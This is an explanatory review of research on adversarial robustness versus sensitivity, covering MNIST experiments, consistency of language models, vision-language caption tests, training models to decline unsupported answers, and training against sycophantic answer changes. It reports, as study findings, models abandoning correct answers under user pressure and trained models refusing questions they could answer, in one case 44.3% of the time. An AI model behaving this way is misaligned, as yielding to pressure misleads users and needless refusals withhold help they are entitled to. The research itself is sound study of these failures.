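An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. Most research on them concerns tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, that make a classifier change its answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call these *sensitivity-based* adversarial examples and contrast them with *invariance-based* ones, where a small change makes people see something different but the classifier's answer stays the same. "Sensitivity" here refers to a fault, since a sensitivity-based example produces what earlier sections called an unwarranted change. An invariance-based example produces what they called a failure to update.

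The usual defence is to train a classifier to give the same answer to every image within some distance ε of a training image. The distance might be the number of pixels that differ, or the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose an image shows a 3, and let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would turn it into a different digit. Pixel distances don't match meaning, so other images further away than ε* still show a 3, for example because the digit has moved slightly to one side. The developer then has two options:

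- If ε is no larger than ε*, the training doesn't cover the more distant 3s, and the classifier may get them wrong.
- If ε is larger than ε*, the covered region includes an image of a different digit, and a classifier that is stable throughout the region must call it a 3.

A distance measure that matched meaning would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would put every image closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. Anyone who had it could classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled image of each digit and using the label of the nearest. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two images as 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

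This proof concerns a single distance that works for every possible pair of images. A tester only needs to know whether each edit in the test changed the correct answer.

### The digit experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. No pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of edited and unedited images. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the handmade ones.

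The researchers gave these images to a classifier that is mathematically guaranteed to label at least 87% of the original test images correctly, even after any change within the 0.4 limit. The classifier agreed with people on 63% of the automated examples (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade ones.

Even the 63% makes the classifier look better than it is, because most of the automated edits did not change the digit people saw. The classifier gave the original label to 96 of the 100 images, so it can have agreed with people on a new digit at most four times. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it also covers images that now show a different digit.

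Other defended classifiers had the same weakness. A second attack changed as few pixels as possible, and its successful edits altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of these images, while five defended ones agreed on 27 to 58%. Classifiers trained to be more stable agreed with people less often after answer-changing edits. Even classifiers trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Changes that small rarely turn one digit into another, so the training seems to do more harm than the argument alone predicts.

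Accuracy on MNIST's test set doesn't reveal the problem because the digits are centred and straightened, and images halfway between two digits are rare. MNIST also contains spurious features that are hard to disturb. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an image shows an 8, even after changes of 0.4 to every pixel.

Tramèr and colleagues use a toy problem to show how training for robustness can favour such a feature. The correct label is the sign of one number, which is always +½ or −½. A second number is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in almost all the data. Noise slightly larger than ½ can flip the sign of the first number but not the second. A model that must withstand noise of up to 0.99 can therefore do very well by relying on the second number alone, although only the first determines the label.

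### Small in pixels or small in meaning

This result assumes that the size of a change is measured in pixels. By one common measure, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image no more than adding noise that nobody would notice. Text has the same problem if developers count characters. Changing "13" to "30" in Mark's problem alters two characters, and so does misspelling his name as "Mrak". A model that ignored every two-character change would still give the original answer, 25, when Mark planted 30 trees.

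When testers choose edits by their meaning, the two criteria no longer conflict in principle, because a model that answers every version correctly meets both. Training could still make a model better on one criterion and worse on the other, because the model learns from a limited set of examples and may pick up a simpler rule than the developer intended.

It helps somewhat to also train on edits chosen by meaning. When Tramèr and colleagues added slightly rotated and shifted digits to their classifiers' training, the classifiers agreed with people more often after answer-changing edits, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar problem in language inference and paraphrase detection, where standard training against answer-preserving changes could make models more likely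 to miss answer-changing ones. Their alternative trains models against both errors.

### Does consistency come with accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness develops on its own once a model has mastered a task, which would suggest that more capable models need not give up one criterion to improve on the other. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. They tested each question in 24 configurations, combining two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three options for random noise in the prompt and two temperatures. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

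Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On the film reviews, the models were 95 to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in every configuration for 81 to 94% of the questions.

Accurate models are bound to be fairly consistent, so the researchers compared these rates with a random baseline, which assumes that a model answers each configuration independently, with a chance of being right equal to its overall accuracy. A model with 97% accuracy would then be right in all 24 configurations on 48% of the questions (0.97²⁴). At 80% accuracy, the baseline is below 1%. Every model's rate was well above its baseline.

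But this baseline is easy to beat because it treats all questions as equally hard. Beating it shows only that errors cluster on particular questions, which is true of nearly any test. The noise floor, measured with 24 runs of an unchanged prompt, would be a better comparison.

The link also has exceptions. The two gpt-oss models were within a point of each other in accuracy on a reading comprehension dataset, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. In another benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analysed, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of 14 models on a set of financial questions (0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its accuracy was 4%. That benchmark measures robustness by how little a model's score varies between versions of a question, so a model that is always wrong gets a perfect robustness score.

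Training that raises accuracy doesn't always make a model more robust. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that training models to follow instructions improves their average performance but leaves most of their dependence on the prompt's wording intact. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest researchers could put less emphasis on measuring robustness. But even on film reviews, an easy task by current standards, models changed their answers to 6 to 19% of the questions.

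The study included no edits that change the correct answer, so it can't show whether sensitivity also rises with accuracy. This matters because models can be robust without being sensitive. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) describes a test of ten robot-control models in which altered instructions lowered performance by 14 to 50 points. Much of the remaining robustness came from models ignoring the instruction altogether.

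### Nine image-text models

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measured sensitivity and robustness in nine models that score how well a caption matches a picture. The test used 40,000 photographs, each with five captions written by people. A program paraphrased the captions, for example by adding "a photo of". It also made false captions by changing one word that named an object, a color or a number.

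The table shows the average change in the matching score after a paraphrase, which should be small, and the average drop after a false edit, which should be large. The last column shows how often the original caption scored higher than the false one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Change after paraphrase | Drop after false edit | Original scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
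| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 87.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |
| SigLIP base, higher resolution | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46.4% |

The models that reacted least to paraphrases were among the best at rejecting false captions, and the SigLIP models were poor at both. A general trade-off would produce the opposite pattern. Models with good average scores were still weaker on some kinds of change. For example, EVA02-CLIP preferred the original caption 96% of the time when the program had changed the object, but only 77% when it had changed a number.

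The SigLIP models do well on ordinary tests, so a score below chance is surprising and could reflect a technical problem in how the test ran them. The first two columns, unlike the last, also depend on how widely each model spreads its scores. The program also didn't check that the captions intended to be false actually were. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, replacing "dog" with "cat" may leave the caption true.

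Comparing finished models also can't show what happens when a developer tries to improve a model. To find that out, researchers have to measure both criteria before and after training.

### Training with altered or missing images

Training on SpuriVerse's misleading pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, and the masking bonus in VisualFLIP rewarded any shift in a model's output probabilities. Either method could therefore have improved sensitivity or robustness while harming the other. Some studies of training measure neither.

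Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Matters*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematics problems with altered images. They put an unrelated picture beside the original, blended in a faint second image, or rotated the original by a small angle, none of which changed the correct answer. Across 15 combinations of dataset and training method, training on the altered images raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.6 points compared with the same training on unaltered images.

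These scores are for ordinary questions. The researchers didn't test whether the model's answers became more stable under such alterations, or whether it still noticed changes to a detail that determines the correct answer. The gains might come just from more varied training material.

Altering images in ways that destroyed information mostly did harm. With one training method, heavy blur cut average accuracy from 51.1% to 40.4%. The training rewarded the original answer even when the blur might have hidden the evidence for it, which could have taught the model to rely less on the image.

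*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trains models for a kind of sensitivity, since the right response changes when the image no longer supports an answer. Each training question is shown with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model should answer when shown the proper image and decline in the other three cases. The researchers trained ten models this way, some more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 training runs. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45 to 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images, compared with 3 to 18% afterwards.

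Training also made the models decline more questions they should have answered. In four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals with the proper image rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% (range 3.5% to 25.0%). In one run with InternVL3-8B, they reached 44.3%, and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Runs with fewer unsupported answers tended to have more of these unnecessary refusals, as happens when a model simply becomes more reluctant to answer.

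The researchers also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only some of the four kinds of image:

| Training images | Unsupported answers | Refusals with the proper image | Accuracy with the proper image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Proper images only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Proper and blank | 61.1% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Training only on proper images raised the model's accuracy by seven points, but it also made the model answer almost every question whose image was blank or wrong. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this harm. Adding blank images to the training data taught the model to decline when the image was blank, but it still answered 92% of the questions with wrong images.

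The study measured both wanted and unwanted refusals, which guards against rewarding a model that declines everything. It didn't measure whether the model switches from one correct answer to another when a detail changes. The full method didn't significantly change accuracy on HallusionBench, which includes pairs of edited and unedited images (56.2% before, 56.7% after). Learning to decline may therefore not help a model notice smaller changes.

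### Resisting pressure and accepting correction

Conversations can directly test the conflict, because a user may challenge a right answer or correct a wrong one. The correct answer to a trivia question is the same in both cases, so accepting a correction isn't sensitivity in the strict sense. But like sensitivity, it requires the model to change its answer, and a model that has only learned to keep its answer when challenged will fail to do that.

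Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions and used the conversations for training. Some copies of each model learned only to resist wrong claims, some only to accept right ones, and some both. In half of the test conversations, the model should keep a right answer, and in the other half it should replace a wrong one. The table shows how often the models responded correctly.

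| Training | Mistral-7B: keep | Mistral-7B: replace | Llama 3.1 8B: keep | Llama 3.1 8B: replace | Llama 3.1 70B: keep | Llama 3.1 70B: replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

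Training only to resist made all three models much worse at accepting corrections. It also didn't make the larger Llama model better at keeping right answers, because in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer. Training on both skills made the Llama models better at both, while Mistral became much better at resisting but slightly worse at accepting corrections.

A separate test shows that measuring only the drop in accuracy after a challenge can be misleading. When the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After resist-only training, accuracy fell by 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9%. After training on both, it started at 73.2% and stayed there.

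In newer experiments, training models to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models on four datasets. After the model answered, a user either suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason or gave a reference note with evidence for the right one. Training only to resist pressure made the models yield less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 it also made them worse at using the evidence. In the most striking case, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 32.9 points less often on a fact-checking dataset but corrected its wrong answers 49 to 54 points less often.

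Training on both goals removed that loss, and the model still gave in less often than before training, by 26.4 points. But seven of the 16 combinations still showed a trade-off. Even training on only one goal didn't always cause a trade-off, since the same Llama model improved on both measures on a dataset about little-known people and things.

The notes in this test always supported the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would score perfectly on accepting evidence. A model could also learn to tell the two situations apart by their wording, resisting "Are you sure?" and trusting "Here is a reference note". Adding some misleading notes would show whether the model had learned to judge the evidence.

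Changing a model's internal activity directly, instead of retraining it, can have the same side effect. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, used this method to make Llama 3 8B agree less with users' opinions, but the model's agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%.

Some of the apparent conflict may come from making models answer too quickly. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 questions from MMLU:

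| Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With longer replies, the model abandoned more right answers but corrected many more wrong ones. Lee also trained a classifier on the model's internal state to predict which wrong answers it would correct. The classifier helped predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, as if a single tendency to change answers caused both, but not when replies were long. This suggests that letting models reason at greater length can partly separate correcting wrong answers from abandoning right ones, though none of the models had more than eight billion parameters.

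Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only when *a* is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%, and its initial accuracy was 66%. A model that started at 90% and changed its answers at the same rates would lose about 8 points.
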